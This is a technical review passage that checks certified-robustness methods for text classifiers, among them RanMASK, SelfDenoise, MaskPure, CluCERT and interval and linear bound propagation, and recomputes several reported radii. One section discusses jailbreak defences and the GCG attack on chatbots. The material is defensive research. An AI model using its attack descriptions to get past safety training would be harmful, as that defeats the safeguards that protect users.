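Zeng and colleagues released RanMASK in 2021 and published the journal version in 2023. They chose masking partly because models such as BERT and RoBERTa, a later model trained in a similar way, learn language by predicting masked words and so can already cope with gaps to some extent. They trained the base classifier by fine-tuning RoBERTa on labelled texts, with a fresh random mask at every training step, at the same rate they later used for voting.

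They certified 1,000 test texts from each dataset. The table gives accuracy on unaltered texts and the median radius they report at selected masking rates. They rank misclassified texts below all others when calculating the median, so a median of five means that at least half of all the texts were both correctly classified and certified for five words.

| Masking rate | AG News accuracy | AG News median radius | SST-2 accuracy | SST-2 median radius |
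|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 91.2% | 1 |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 | 84.3% | 1 |
| 70% | 94.5% | 2 | 83.3% | 2 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 81.4% | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 49.6% | none |
| 95% | 85.8% | 5 | not reported | not reported |

The headline radii of five and two words are the same in both versions of the paper. Accuracy on AG News falls by about five points between the lightest masking and the 90% rate. On SST-2, reaching a radius of two words lowers accuracy by about nine points from the best accuracy of 92.4%, which the model achieved at masking rates of 20% and 30%.

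These radii come from a more generous rule than the one derived above. Zeng and colleagues multiply Δ by an overlap factor, β, which is the probability that the base classifier still gives the label to a masked copy of the original when at least one of the positions to be changed is visible. They estimate β with the overall vote share, which is safe only if the words the attacker chooses are no more influential than average. For a 43-word news item with four visible words, five changes give a Δ of 0.402. Certifying them requires a vote share above 0.902 under the basic rule, but only above 0.836 with the overlap factor.

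Some of the reported radii are too large under either rule. At a masking rate of 40%, each word is visible in about 60% of the copies, so an attacker who changes one word can affect most of the vote. The overlap factor doesn't change this, because even with unanimous votes the guaranteed share is only 1 − Δ, or 40%. The largest certifiable radius is therefore zero, yet the table shows a median of one on both datasets. At 60% masking, the rule can certify at most one word for a typical AG News item, but the reported median is two.

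The printed algorithm would produce this error. It increases the number of changed words until the test fails, then returns the number that failed instead of the last one that passed. So a correctly labelled text with no certifiable change gets a radius of one instead of zero. If the experiments followed the printed algorithm throughout, every radius in the table is one word too high, and the headline radii should be four words on AG News and one on SST-2.

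The formula for Δ also requires that all sets of visible words be equally likely. Zeng and colleagues tried a different scheme on SST-2 that uses a language model to mask unlikely words more often, since an attacker may have put them there. With 30% of the words masked, this scheme raised accuracy under the TextFooler attack from 12.9% to 23.4%. They used it only in tests against attacks, and their certificate doesn't cover it. *RobustMask* (2025) applies random masking to models that rank documents.

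### How far the certificate falls short

Levine and Feizi's MNIST experiment gives a rough idea of the total loss. With 45 visible pixels, the median certified radius was eight pixels. Even with unanimous votes, the formula for Δ allows a radius of at most 11 for images of that size. Levine and Feizi also attacked the smoothed classifier on 275 test images, using a method that tries to change as few pixels as possible. The attack had to change a median of 31 pixels to make the classifier err or abstain. Better votes could therefore close at most three pixels of the 23-pixel gap. The rest must come from the proof's worst-case assumption or from the attack's failure to find smaller changes.

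RanMASK's results suggest that the attack's share could be large when the target is a voting classifier. At 90% masking on AG News, the smoothed classifier kept 55.1% accuracy under TextFooler, compared with 15.8% for an undefended RoBERTa model. But in another test, with BERT as the base classifier and only 5% of the words masked, accuracy under the same attack was 68.6%, even though no one-word change can be certified at that masking rate. Averaging the base classifier's raw scores instead of counting votes reduced accuracy to 13.2%.

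Zeng and colleagues explain that with so little masking, nearly all the copies vote the same way. Changing one word barely moves the count, so TextFooler's greedy search can't identify which words matter. Zeng and colleagues recommend averaging raw scores instead of counting votes when testing a defence. The 31 pixels on MNIST could therefore be well above the true median radius.

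## Why are bounds over word embeddings loose?

Bound propagation uses the model's weights, unlike the proof for random masking. Its bounds are loose instead because of the boxes drawn around words and the ranges computed layer by layer.

### From words to a box

Jia and colleagues used the simplest version of the method, interval bound propagation, which they adapted from work on images. With it, they didn't have to test every variant of a text. The median IMDB review has 10^31 variants, which would take about 300 trillion years to test at a billion per second, and one review has 10^271 variants.

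In each embedding coordinate, the box around a word and its permitted substitutes runs from the lowest value among these words to the highest.

Suppose embeddings have two coordinates, x and y, and a text consists of one word at (0, 0). Its two substitutes are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the label flips if x + y exceeds 1.5. That sum is 0, 1 and 1 for the three words, so none of them flips the label. But the box around them runs from 0 to 1 in both coordinates, so it also contains the corner (1, 1), where the sum is 2. The proof has to cover the whole box, so it fails even though no word is at that corner.

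The convex hull of the three points, which is the smallest convex region that contains them, would remove this error. Here it is a triangle, and x + y never exceeds 1 inside it. The hull works for any linear score, because the highest value always occurs at a corner, and every corner is a word. It can fail when the score is nonlinear. For example, if the score is x times y and the label flips above 0.2, all three words score 0, but the point (0.5, 0.5) on the edge of the triangle scores 0.25 and flips the label.

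Removing a substitute also shrinks the box. Without the word at (0, 1), the box is the line from (0, 0) to (1, 0), and the proof succeeds, although it no longer covers the removed word. Jia and colleagues similarly shorten their lists at test time by dropping substitutes that are too unlikely in the sentence according to a language model. This does not establish that the remaining words are real synonyms. A stricter check of meaning could shrink the boxes further, but it could not be applied to the corner (1, 1), which corresponds to no text.

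### Why close synonyms can still give a loose box

The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes these boxes as "pretty tight" because similar words tend to have similar embeddings. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) reports that the resulting bounds are "very loose" unless the developer trains the model for this kind of verification.

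Both descriptions can be right, because small differences add up over many coordinates. Jia and colleagues start from embeddings with 300 coordinates. Suppose a synonym is 0.1 higher than the original word in every coordinate, and a linear score adds half of the coordinates and subtracts the other half. The differences cancel, so the two words have the same score. But the box also contains points where only the added coordinates rise, or only the subtracted ones, so the score can move by 150 × 0.1 = 15 in either direction.

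The 2019 study tested whether the bounds were loose because the region around the substitutes had a large volume. It switched to counter-fitted embeddings, which place synonyms closer together and antonyms further apart. This increased the number of verified examples by up to 33.2%, with the largest gain for normally trained models and a single substitution.

### How the error grows with depth

The rule for computing a range depends on the type of layer. A linear layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds the results. To find the highest possible output, the method takes the upper end of each input that has a positive weight and the lower end of each input that has a negative weight. For ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero, the method only needs to apply the function to the two ends of the range. When the network multiplies two uncertain numbers, the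 highest and lowest possible results are always among the four products of their endpoints.

Each of these rules gives the exact range for independent inputs. When the inputs are related, as in x − x, the range can be too wide, and this error can grow from layer to layer.

For example, suppose one layer rotates every point by 45 degrees and the next rotates it back, so together they leave every point where it started. After the first rotation, the smallest upright box around the rotated unit square has sides of length 1.41. The method treats every point in this larger box as possible, so the second rotation produces a box with sides of length 2. Five such pairs of layers would give a box 32 times as wide as the original.

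Jia and colleagues suggest that this build-up may make bounds loose for recurrent networks such as the LSTM, which reads a text one word at a time. In a review of more than 200 words, the effect of an early word passes through a long chain of calculations.

### What the gap to an attack shows

Jia and colleagues measured certified accuracy and accuracy under a genetic attack, which repeatedly alters and combines a population of 60 candidate texts. The share of texts that the model classifies correctly in every permitted variant must lie between the two figures. They tested models on IMDB reviews and on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for which the model decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The table shows some of their results for a convolutional network (CNN), an LSTM and a small attention model.

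| Dataset and model | Training | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, CNN | standard | 7.9% | 0.1% | 7.8 |
| IMDB, CNN | data augmentation | 35.2% | 0.3% | 34.9 |
| IMDB, CNN | interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% | 0.8 |
| IMDB, LSTM | interval bounds | 64.7% | 63.0% | 1.7 |
| SNLI, attention model | data augmentation | 70.8% | 1.4% | 69.4 |
| SNLI, attention model | interval bounds | 73.7% | 72.4% | 1.3 |

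The SNLI model trained with data augmentation withstood the attack almost as well as the model trained on interval bounds, but almost none of its robustness could be certified. Its accuracy under attack was 69.4 points higher than its certified accuracy, and loose bounds account for at most that difference. They may account for less, since a better attack might have fooled the model more often.

Training on interval bounds nearly closes the gap. The objective combines the ordinary loss with the worst loss the intervals allow, so the model learns weights that keep the ranges narrow. Jia and colleagues began with tiny boxes and gradually expanded them. Using full-sized boxes from the start reduced the CNN's certified accuracy by 5 points.

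Loose bounds may still limit which models a developer can train successfully, an effect that the 0.8-point gap doesn't measure. On unaltered reviews, the CNN's accuracy fell from 89% with standard training to 81% with interval training. The interval-trained CNN reached only 86% even on its own training data. Jia and colleagues think tighter bounds or better optimization might improve the fit.

They also reduced the looseness by having the model learn a transformation of each word's embedding and applying it before drawing the box. In the three-word example, the new coordinates could be u = x + y and v = x − y. The words would then be at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1), and u would run from 0 to 1. Since u is the score, the proof would succeed. If the box were drawn before the transformation, u would run from 0 to 2 and the proof would fail again. In their tests, CNNs reached at most 52.2% certified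 accuracy on the development reviews when the transformation was left out or applied after drawing the box.

Giving all linked synonyms the same embedding would shrink every box to a point, but Jia and colleagues found that this would lose too much information. Chains of neighbours connected 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary, so "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible" would all have had the same embedding.

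### Convex hulls and linear bounds

Some researchers have used the convex hull to train models without certifying them. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, classify the methods of Zhou and colleagues (2020) and Dong and colleagues (2021) as adversarial training within the hull. Training this way can make a model harder to attack, but it doesn't prove that every point in the hull gets the same label. Bouri and Saoud report that, for a CNN on IMDB, Dong and colleagues' method was 74.0% to 75.5% accurate under three attacks, compared with about 76% for interval training. On unaltered reviews, Dong and colleagues' method was more accurate than interval training, at 84.8% compared with 81.7%.

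Linear relaxation can tighten a certificate by tracking how the numbers in a network are related. For each number, the verifier stores two linear functions of the input instead of a range, one never above the true value and one never below it. Related terms can then cancel, so the two rotations in the earlier example would return the original coordinates with no widening. Only nonlinear steps would add error.

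*Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) applies this to synonym lists. Once the verifier has a linear lower bound on the score, it can evaluate that bound at the embeddings of the actual words instead of over a box. It can also account for a limit on how many words the attacker replaces. Each word contributes separately to a linear function, so the verifier can go through the text word by word and record the lowest possible total for each number of replacements.

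Suppose the label is safe while the score stays positive, and this lower bound on the score is 1.0 for the original text. The worst substitutes for four words would lower the bound by 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Replacing any two words leaves the bound at 0.1 or higher, so the label is safe against two replacements. Replacing all four could lower the bound to −0.2, so a certificate for unlimited replacements would fail. The bound may still be loose, because the linear function only approximates the network from below.

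### Why transformers were harder

BERT and similar models are transformers, which use layers of self-attention to relate every word in a text to every other word. Each self-attention layer computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for each word. It multiplies each word's query by the keys of all the words, converts the results into weights, and uses those weights to average the values.

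Jia and colleagues had derived interval rules for a small attention model, but *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) identifies two difficulties with full transformers. Self-attention multiplies uncertain numbers by each other, whereas most layers multiply them by fixed weights. Every output also depends on every word, so tracking these relationships takes a lot of time and memory.

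Shi and colleagues describe their verification method as the first for transformers. Suppose a query number q and a key number k can each lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Their linear upper bound on the product qk is then q, because multiplying q by a number no larger than 1 can't increase it. To save time and memory, they calculate bounds forwards through the self-attention layers and use a slower, tighter backward calculation elsewhere. Their certified bounds were significantly tighter than those from interval propagation.

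They verify balls around the embeddings of selected words, not lists of synonyms, so a certificate covers a synonym only if its embedding falls within the ball. A ball can fit the words better or worse than a box. In the three-word example, a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0) contains all three words, and x + y reaches only 1.41 inside it, so the proof succeeds. In the 300-coordinate example, a ball large enough to include the synonym would let the score move by 30 in either direction, twice as far as the box allows. Regions around the embeddings of whole sentences have a similar problem.

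The upper bound on the product is often loose as well. When q is 1 and k is 0, the product is 0 but the bound is 1. An upper bound of k would be exact at that point, but just as loose when q is 0 and k is 1. The smaller of the two bounds is at least as good everywhere, but it isn't linear, and keeping both options for every product would make the computation grow exponentially.

*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) uses ReLU to combine the two bounds. The smaller of q and k equals q − ReLU(q − k), and good linear bounds for ReLU already exist. One version of the method chooses a bound by a fixed rule, while the other searches for a better combination, stopping as soon as it can certify the text.

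They tested both versions on 1,400 verification tasks, using ten models trained on two sentiment datasets. The models included TinyBERT, a compressed version of BERT. For most tasks, the new bounds were more precise than those of Shi and colleagues, but they took longer to compute. Liu and colleagues still describe transformer verification as "at a very early stage". Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues have also developed a verifier, and Wei, Wu and colleagues have developed bounds on softmax, the function that produces the attention weights. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) cites both.

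### The Growth Bound Matrix

Bouri and Saoud bound how quickly a model's outputs can change instead of computing a range for every layer. Each entry in their Growth Bound Matrix, M, is an upper limit on how sensitive one output is to one input coordinate, anywhere in the permitted input region. If a substitute changes coordinate j by δ_j, then output i changes by at most

Σ_j M_ij × |δ_j|

In the three-word example, both entries are 1. Each substitute changes a single coordinate by 1, so the score rises by at most 1 and the label is safe. In the 300-coordinate example, the bound is 300 × 0.1 = 30, twice the box's limit of 15, although the score doesn't change at all. The matrix leaves out the signs of the changes, so opposite effects can't cancel in the bound.

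Bouri and Saoud derived these matrices for parts of CNNs, LSTMs and S4, another sequence model. During training, they added the sum of the matrix entries to the loss, which encouraged the model to become less sensitive. For a BiLSTM, which reads text in both directions, each pass through the IMDB training data took 25 seconds, compared with almost five minutes for interval training.

They report a "certified robust accuracy" of 84.3% on IMDB, 16.7 points above the 67.6% of a model trained with interval propagation. In their results table, both figures are accuracies of BiLSTMs under PSO, an attack that searches for damaging combinations of substitutes. The 84.3% is therefore not comparable with the 74.2% that Jia and colleagues certified for their CNN.

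The results show a practical benefit. The CNN trained with the matrix was 90.2% accurate on unaltered IMDB reviews, compared with 81.7% for interval training. Under PWWS, an attack that uses WordNet synonyms, the two were almost equal at 76.3% and 75.9%. Under PSO, another attack, the matrix-trained CNN was ahead by 8.4 points.

### The Smooth Growth Bound Tensor

Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, extend the method by also limiting how quickly the sensitivities themselves can change. The limits form a Smooth Growth Bound Tensor, T, and the new bound on the change in output i is

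Σ_j M_ij × |δ_j| + ½ Σ_j Σ_k T_ijk × |δ_j| × |δ_k|

For the same model, the new bound can never be tighter than the earlier one, because its first term is the whole of the earlier bound and its second term can't be negative. They nevertheless describe it as giving tighter certified robustness.

A second-order bound can be tighter if it uses the sensitivity at the original text instead of the maximum over the whole region. For example, the function tanh flattens out for large inputs, so increasing its input from 2 to 2.1 raises its output by only 0.006. The matrix bound allows a change of 0.100, because the maximum slope of tanh is 1, and the tensor bound allows 0.104. Using the slope at 2, which is 0.071, would reduce the second-order bound to 0.011. The proof by Bouri and colleagues starts with the local slope but then replaces it with the maximum.

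Training with the tensor could still produce a smoother model that is easier to certify. For the BiLSTM, however, they compute the tensor only for the last step in each reading direction. A certificate for a change to an earlier word would also have to account for how that change propagates through all the steps between that word and the last step.

The improvement in certified robust accuracy of "up to 23.4%" claimed in the abstract comes from a CNN on Yahoo! Answers, a dataset of questions in ten topics. It is again a difference in accuracy under attack. The model scored 90.7% under the PSO attack, compared with 67.3% for the matrix method.

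The two scores also appear to have different denominators. Bouri and colleagues define accuracy under attack as a share of texts that the model classified correctly beforehand. This explains how the CNN could score 90.7% under attack when its accuracy on unaltered texts was only 63.3%. The figures for the matrix method are identical to those in the 2025 paper, which used randomly sampled test texts. Multiplying the new scores by accuracy on unaltered texts gives a rough comparison on the same basis:

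| Dataset and model | Tensor: accuracy on unaltered texts | Tensor: accuracy under PSO, as reported | Tensor: estimated share of all texts | Matrix: accuracy under PSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, CNN | 79.4% | 92.3% | 73.3% | 84.3% |
| IMDB, BiLSTM | 88.4% | 92.4% | 81.7% | 84.3% |
| Yahoo! Answers, CNN | 63.3% | 90.7% | 57.4% | 67.3% |
| Yahoo! Answers, BiLSTM | 66.4% | 89.8% | 59.6% | 68.6% |

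On this estimate, the tensor method does worse than the matrix method in all four cases. The reported gain of 23.4 points becomes a loss of about 10 points.

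## Does checking the meaning of perturbed samples enlarge the certificate?

Only smoothing could benefit from checking what the noisy copies mean, because bound propagation doesn't make any. Wang and colleagues criticize earlier smoothing methods because masking breaks up a text's grammar and meaning, and a language model that fills in the masks may insert words that don't fit.

### How lost meaning could shrink the radius

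Masking can hide the word that decides the label. If a mask covers "intact" in "The tenderness of the piece is still intact", the base classifier has to guess. Filling the gap can be worse, because "missing" fits as well as "intact" but reverses the meaning. The classifier would be right to label the new sentence negative, but its vote would count against the original's positive label.

Enough of these votes can reduce the radius. In the earlier example of a 20-word text with two visible words, certifying three changes required a vote share above 0.784, and certifying five required more than 0.947. Suppose 70% of the noisy copies are still readable to the classifier, which labels 95% of those correctly. On the other 30% it guesses and is right half the time. The vote share is then 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.815, which certifies three changes. Repairing or discarding the unreadable copies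 would raise the share to 0.95. If the same thresholds still applied, the radius would be five.

Noise makes texts harder for language models to read. In *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) gave the chatbot Vicuna noisy versions of 50 harmful prompts that had already got past its safety training. With random character swaps at a rate of 30%, Vicuna said it couldn't understand 76% of the prompts. With 30% of the words masked, it said so for 14% of them, and when it filled in the masks before answering, it said so for none.

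They found a similar effect on sentiment. Masking 5% of the words, about one per sentence, lowered the accuracy of Alpaca, an open instruction-following model, from 89% to 84% on SST-2. Filling in the masks before classification raised it to 90%. On AG News, masking lowered accuracy from 85% to 82%, and filling in the masks raised it to 84%.

Refilling can therefore correct wrong votes when little of the text is masked. But under a majority vote, certifying robustness to even a one-word change requires masking more than half of the text, so a useful remedy has to work at much higher masking rates.

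### SelfDenoise: filling in the masks or deleting them

RanMASK needs a base classifier that has been fine-tuned on masked text. Fine-tuning a large language model is expensive, and outsiders can't do it if the company keeps the weights private. In *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that smoothing such a model without fine-tuning could give a small radius because the model hasn't learned to handle random masks. In their method, SelfDenoise, the model repairs each noisy copy before labelling it.

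The prompt contains some examples and an instruction to replace every mask with a suitable word, keeping the sentence natural and the same length. SelfDenoise does not check the result. When few words remain visible, the model's guesses may change the sentence's meaning, so at masking rates of 70% or more SelfDenoise deletes the masks and gives the classifier only the remaining words.

Both papers compare SelfDenoise with RanMASK, using Alpaca without fine-tuning as the base classifier for each method. When the certificate had to cover changes to 5% of the words, SelfDenoise's certified accuracy was 11.5% higher on SST-2 and 26.3% higher on AG News. Ji and colleagues certified only 100 texts per dataset, drew 500 noisy copies of each text, and ran each experiment once. With 100 texts, a difference in percentage points would be a whole number, so these must be relative gains.

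The masking rate for each size of change was the one that worked best on separate validation texts. The rates chosen for SelfDenoise show which repair produced the gains.

| Share of words changed | Best masking rate, SST-2 | Best masking rate, AG News |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 50% |
| 2% | 20% | 50% |
| 3% | 30% | 70% |
| 4% | 30% | 80% |
| 5% | 70% | 80% |
| 10% | 90% | 90% |

A 4% certificate covers less than one word of a 19-word sentence, so it allows no changes and certified accuracy equals ordinary accuracy. The same is true of a 2% certificate for a typical AG News item. At these sizes, the best masking rate was low and the model filled in the masks. Once the certificate had to cover about one whole word, the best rate rose to 70% or more. SelfDenoise deletes the masks at those rates instead of filling them in, so the gains at 5% came from deletion.

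Deleting masks may help because the remaining text looks more familiar to the model, even though deletion doesn't restore any lost meaning. Models like Alpaca learn by predicting the next word and, unlike BERT, never see a mask symbol in their original training. SelfDenoise's certified results support the view that poor votes limit the radius, but they don't support the idea that restoring the copies' meaning is the way to improve the votes.

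### MaskPure: a separate model for refilling

In *MaskPure*, Gietz and Kalita (2024) refilled the masked words with a model better suited to the task. They fine-tuned BERT to predict masked words in AG News items so that its guesses would resemble real news text. A second BERT model, fine-tuned only on ordinary news items, labelled the refilled copies.

MaskPure and RanMASK have the same median radius at equal masking rates: one word at 40% and 50%, and two words at 60% and 70%. MaskPure was slightly less accurate at the higher of these rates, with 93.1% at 70% masking compared with 94.5% for RanMASK. RanMASK reached a median radius of five words, but it needed 90% masking to do so, and the MaskPure paper tested rates only up to 70%.

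The comparison is uneven because RanMASK used the stronger RoBERTa model and fine-tuned it separately for each masking rate. MaskPure matched RanMASK's radii without fine-tuning its classifier on masked text. Refilling may therefore substitute for fine-tuning, but there is no sign that it gives a larger radius.

Gietz and Kalita also report a median radius of one word when masking only 10% of the text, the same as RanMASK at 40%, and present this as a gain in efficiency. Neither figure can be right, because both rates mask less than half of the text. They estimated their radii much as Zeng and colleagues did, so the one-word error in RanMASK's printed algorithm would explain the result.

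MaskPure did better against actual attacks, though much of this depended on how it reported the votes. With 30% of the words masked and 11 copies per text, its accuracy on AG News under TextFooler was 84.0% when it output only the winning label and 53.5% when it averaged the classifier's scores, even though it refilled the masked words the same way in both cases. RanMASK had a similar gap between counting votes and averaging scores.

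### Training the model to read incomplete text

Developers with access to the weights can leave the noisy copies as they are and train the model to understand them. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) do this to protect a chatbot from jailbreaks, prompts written to make it comply with harmful requests. The two labels are refusal and compliance.

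To make a noisy copy, they hide a random selection of the user's tokens by blocking the model's attention to them. The fixed instructions around the user's text stay intact, and the visible tokens keep their original positions. They avoid mask symbols, which they say would harm a model that had never trained with them. During training, they vary the share of visible tokens and teach the model to give the right safety label from those tokens alone. Zeng and colleagues had already fine-tuned RoBERTa on masked text in much the same way, but at a fixed masking rate.

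If this training works, it raises the vote share without discarding any copies, and the ordinary proof for masking still applies. However, the radii that Cheng and colleagues report for Llama-3-8B are much too large. Their proof, like Levine and Feizi's, requires the top label's lead over the runner-up to exceed 2Δ, where Δ is the overlap probability. But their theorem and algorithm require a lead of only 2Δ − 1.

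With 70% of the tokens visible, Δ is 0.7 for a single changed token, so the proof requires a lead of 1.4, which is impossible, while the printed rule requires only 0.4. The next table compares the reported radii with the largest that the proof allows for unanimous votes. It also gives the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Visible tokens | Reported median radius | Largest radius the proof allows | MMLU accuracy |
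|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |
| 90% | 1 | 0 | 68.3% |

The paper recommends showing the model 70% of the tokens, because it then answers MMLU questions almost as well as it does with 90%. But at that rate, the method can't certify robustness to even one token change. The defence may still work in practice, since it reduced the success rate of GCG, an attack that uses the model's gradients to search for harmful additions to a prompt, from 84.2% to 1.2%. The main results don't include the same smoothing without the special training, so they don't show how much the training contributed.

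### How CluCERT filters the noisy copies

SelfDenoise, MaskPure and noise-augmented training all count the vote of every noisy copy. CluCERT, which Wang and colleagues published in the proceedings of the AAAI conference, discards some of the copies before the vote. It works as follows:

1. A language model rates the importance of every word on a four-level scale, in response to several differently worded prompts. CluCERT combines the ratings and keeps a fixed number of the most important words. This is the Refine step. All the later steps use the shortened text, and the certified radius counts changes to that text.
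2. For each word that remains, CluCERT collects possible substitutes. They come from WordNet, a dictionary database that groups words by meaning, from the ten nearest words in a set of embeddings called GloVe, and from a list of pairs for the subject, such as "movie" and "film".
3. It puts each substitute into the sentence and uses BERT to measure how similar the new sentence is to the original. If the similarity is below a threshold, it drops the substitute.
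4. To make a noisy copy, it picks a fixed share of the positions at random and replaces each word there with one of its remaining substitutes. If a word has none, the original word stays.
5. Sentence-BERT, a model that represents the meaning of a whole sentence as a vector, processes each copy. A clustering algorithm called DBSCAN then groups copies whose vectors are close together. CluCERT keeps the largest group and discards the rest.
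6. The base classifier labels the copies in that group, and the most common label wins. If its lead over the second most common label could easily be due to chance, CluCERT abstains.
7. CluCERT draws a second sample of copies, filters it in the same way and computes cautious estimates of the vote shares. It then finds the largest number of changes for which the winner's lead exceeds 2γΔ, where Δ is the overlap probability and γ is the overlap factor.

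CluCERT replaces words with synonyms it looks up, so its copies contain no mask symbols. SelfDenoise and MaskPure instead hide words and use a language model to infer them from the surrounding text. CluCERT's copies should therefore stay closer to the original, even before any filtering.

The clustering step compares the copies with one another, not with the original. Wang and colleagues expect copies that keep the meaning to gather in the largest group and the bad ones to scatter across smaller groups. This is plausible when bad substitutes change the meaning in different ways. But if one poor synonym appears in most of the copies and shifts their meaning in the same direction, those copies could form the largest group, and CluCERT would discard the ones that had kept the original meaning.

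Filtering also leaves fewer votes, which makes the estimate of the vote share less certain. This effect is usually small. With 850 correct votes out of 1,000, the cautious estimate is 0.830. If filtering removed 300 copies, an increase of less than half a percentage point in the share of correct votes among the remaining 700 would be enough to give the same estimate. The paper doesn't report how many copies CluCERT discards.

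### How much clustering adds

Wang and colleagues tested CluCERT on SST-2, AG News and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems for which the label is the final number. They used ChatGPT-3.5 as the base classifier, with 2,000 texts from each dataset, 1,000 noisy copies of each text and a confidence level of 95%. They state that they applied the Refine step to the two earlier methods. The table gives the average certified radii, measured in words, and the gains calculated from them.

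| Dataset | RanMASK | SelfDenoise | CluCERT without clustering | Full CluCERT | Gain over SelfDenoise | Part due to clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 1.24 | 1.38 | 1.51 | 1.58 | 0.20 | 0.07 (35%) |
| AG News | 2.78 | 3.08 | 3.38 | 3.51 | 0.43 | 0.13 (30%) |
| GSM8K | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.05 | 1.16 | 0.24 | 0.11 (46%) |

Full CluCERT has the largest average radius on every dataset, but more than half of its gain over SelfDenoise remains without clustering. On SST-2, clustering adds 0.07 to the average radius, equivalent to one extra word for seven in every 100 texts. It raises the average by about 4% on AG News and about 10% on GSM8K.

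The paper gives no error bars for these averages, but it gives the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average), which is enough for a rough estimate. If the two versions of CluCERT had been tested on separate random samples of 2,000 texts, the 95% margin of error for the difference between them would be about 0.10 on SST-2, 0.17 on AG News and 0.08 on GSM8K. The gain from clustering is larger than this margin only on GSM8K. CluCERT's total gain over SelfDenoise is well outside the margin on all three datasets.

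This calculation probably understates the evidence for clustering. If both versions ran on the same texts, as seems likely, comparing their results text by text would give a smaller margin of error. Wang and colleagues also report that clustering consistently raised certified accuracy across different numbers of changed words, so the effect may well be real, though small.

The GSM8K radii are also hard to interpret. The certificate is supposed to cover every possible replacement, including "5" for "3", which would normally change the correct answer to a math problem. A valid certificate would then prove that the model makes a mistake, as with "ruined" in place of "intact", so a larger radius wouldn't mean better performance.

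### Attacks and running time

Wang and colleagues also attacked the methods, this time with Vicuna as the base classifier. They used DeepWordBug and TextBugger, an attack that combines misspellings with word replacements. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Dataset and attack | RanMASK | SelfDenoise | CluCERT without Refine | Full CluCERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, TextBugger | 47.1% | 34.4% | 32.7% | 29.8% |
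| AG News, DeepWordBug | 42.6% | 30.9% | 28.5% | 26.9% |
| SST-2, TextBugger | 52.3% | 44.6% | 45.5% | 41.3% |
| SST-2, DeepWordBug | 47.4% | 35.7% | 33.3% | 31.2% |

CluCERT resisted attacks best in all four combinations of attack and dataset. But without Refine, the step that shortens the text, it did slightly worse than SelfDenoise against TextBugger on SST-2, so its advantage there depended on that step. The CluCERT paper also attributes the improvement on AG News mainly to Refine. The experiments didn't include attacks on a version without clustering, so the results don't show whether filtering by meaning made the classifier harder to attack.

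CluCERT also processes 1,000 copies of a text about 6.8 times as fast as SelfDenoise, by its paper's estimate. It saves time mainly by looking up synonyms instead of asking a language model to fill in each copy. Clustering is an extra step and doesn't contribute to the speedup. SelfDenoise can also avoid most of the language model computation by deleting the masks, as it did at the masking rates that gave it useful certificates.

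### What else could have raised the votes

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of checking meaning, because CluCERT's similarity threshold also checks meaning. The paper describes this threshold in two ways. According to the main text, CluCERT compares each finished copy with the original. According to the appendix, it compares the original with a version in which only one word has been replaced. The appendix's test is weaker, since ten substitutes that are each acceptable alone could together change the meaning of a sentence.

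It is unclear whether Wang and colleagues kept either form of the threshold when they removed clustering. If they did, the version "without clustering" still checked meaning, and the gains of 0.07 to 0.13 words understate what the checks contributed together. If they didn't, those gains may come from both clustering and the threshold, and the rest of the improvement over SelfDenoise came from using synonyms. A test with each check switched off in turn would settle this. Its write-up would also need to include the share of words replaced, the similarity threshold and the length of the shortened text, which the paper omits.

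The threshold can also raise the vote share without making the classifier more robust. A stricter threshold removes more substitutes, and a word with no substitutes left stays unchanged in the copy. The copies are then more like the original and more likely to get the same label. If the threshold rejected every substitute, all 1,000 copies would be identical to the original, and a consistent classifier would give a unanimous vote. Even then, the formula for the radius would treat the chosen positions as hidden.

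## Is the guarantee still valid after samples are filtered?

The formula for the radius assumes that a hidden word has no influence on the noisy copy. If CluCERT's similarity threshold rejected every substitute, that assumption would be false for every word in the text. There would be no noise, so the smoothed classifier would give the same answers as its base classifier. Suppose this happens with the earlier BERT model as the base classifier and the sentence "The tenderness of the piece is still intact". The vote is unanimously positive. If the settings nominally leave one word in eight visible, Δ is 3/8 for three changes, and the formula certifies a radius of three. But BERT labels the sentence negative when "untouched" replaces "intact". If the threshold also rejects every substitute for the changed sentence, this one replacement flips the smoothed classifier's label, despite the certified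 radius of three.

This case is extreme, but milder versions of the same problem affect several steps in RanMASK and CluCERT. We found no published critique of these steps and no reply from the authors, so the checks below are our own. The version of CluCERT that Wang and colleagues published in March 2026 has the same theorems as the preprint.

### The overlap factor

RanMASK multiplies Δ by β, the share of the affected copies that vote for the winning label on the original text. This is correct in principle, because an attack can remove only those votes.

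But β depends on which positions the attacker chooses, which the defender doesn't know in advance. Zeng and colleagues replace β with the label's overall vote share. Gietz and Kalita do the same for MaskPure, and *RobustMask* estimates β as an average over random positions.

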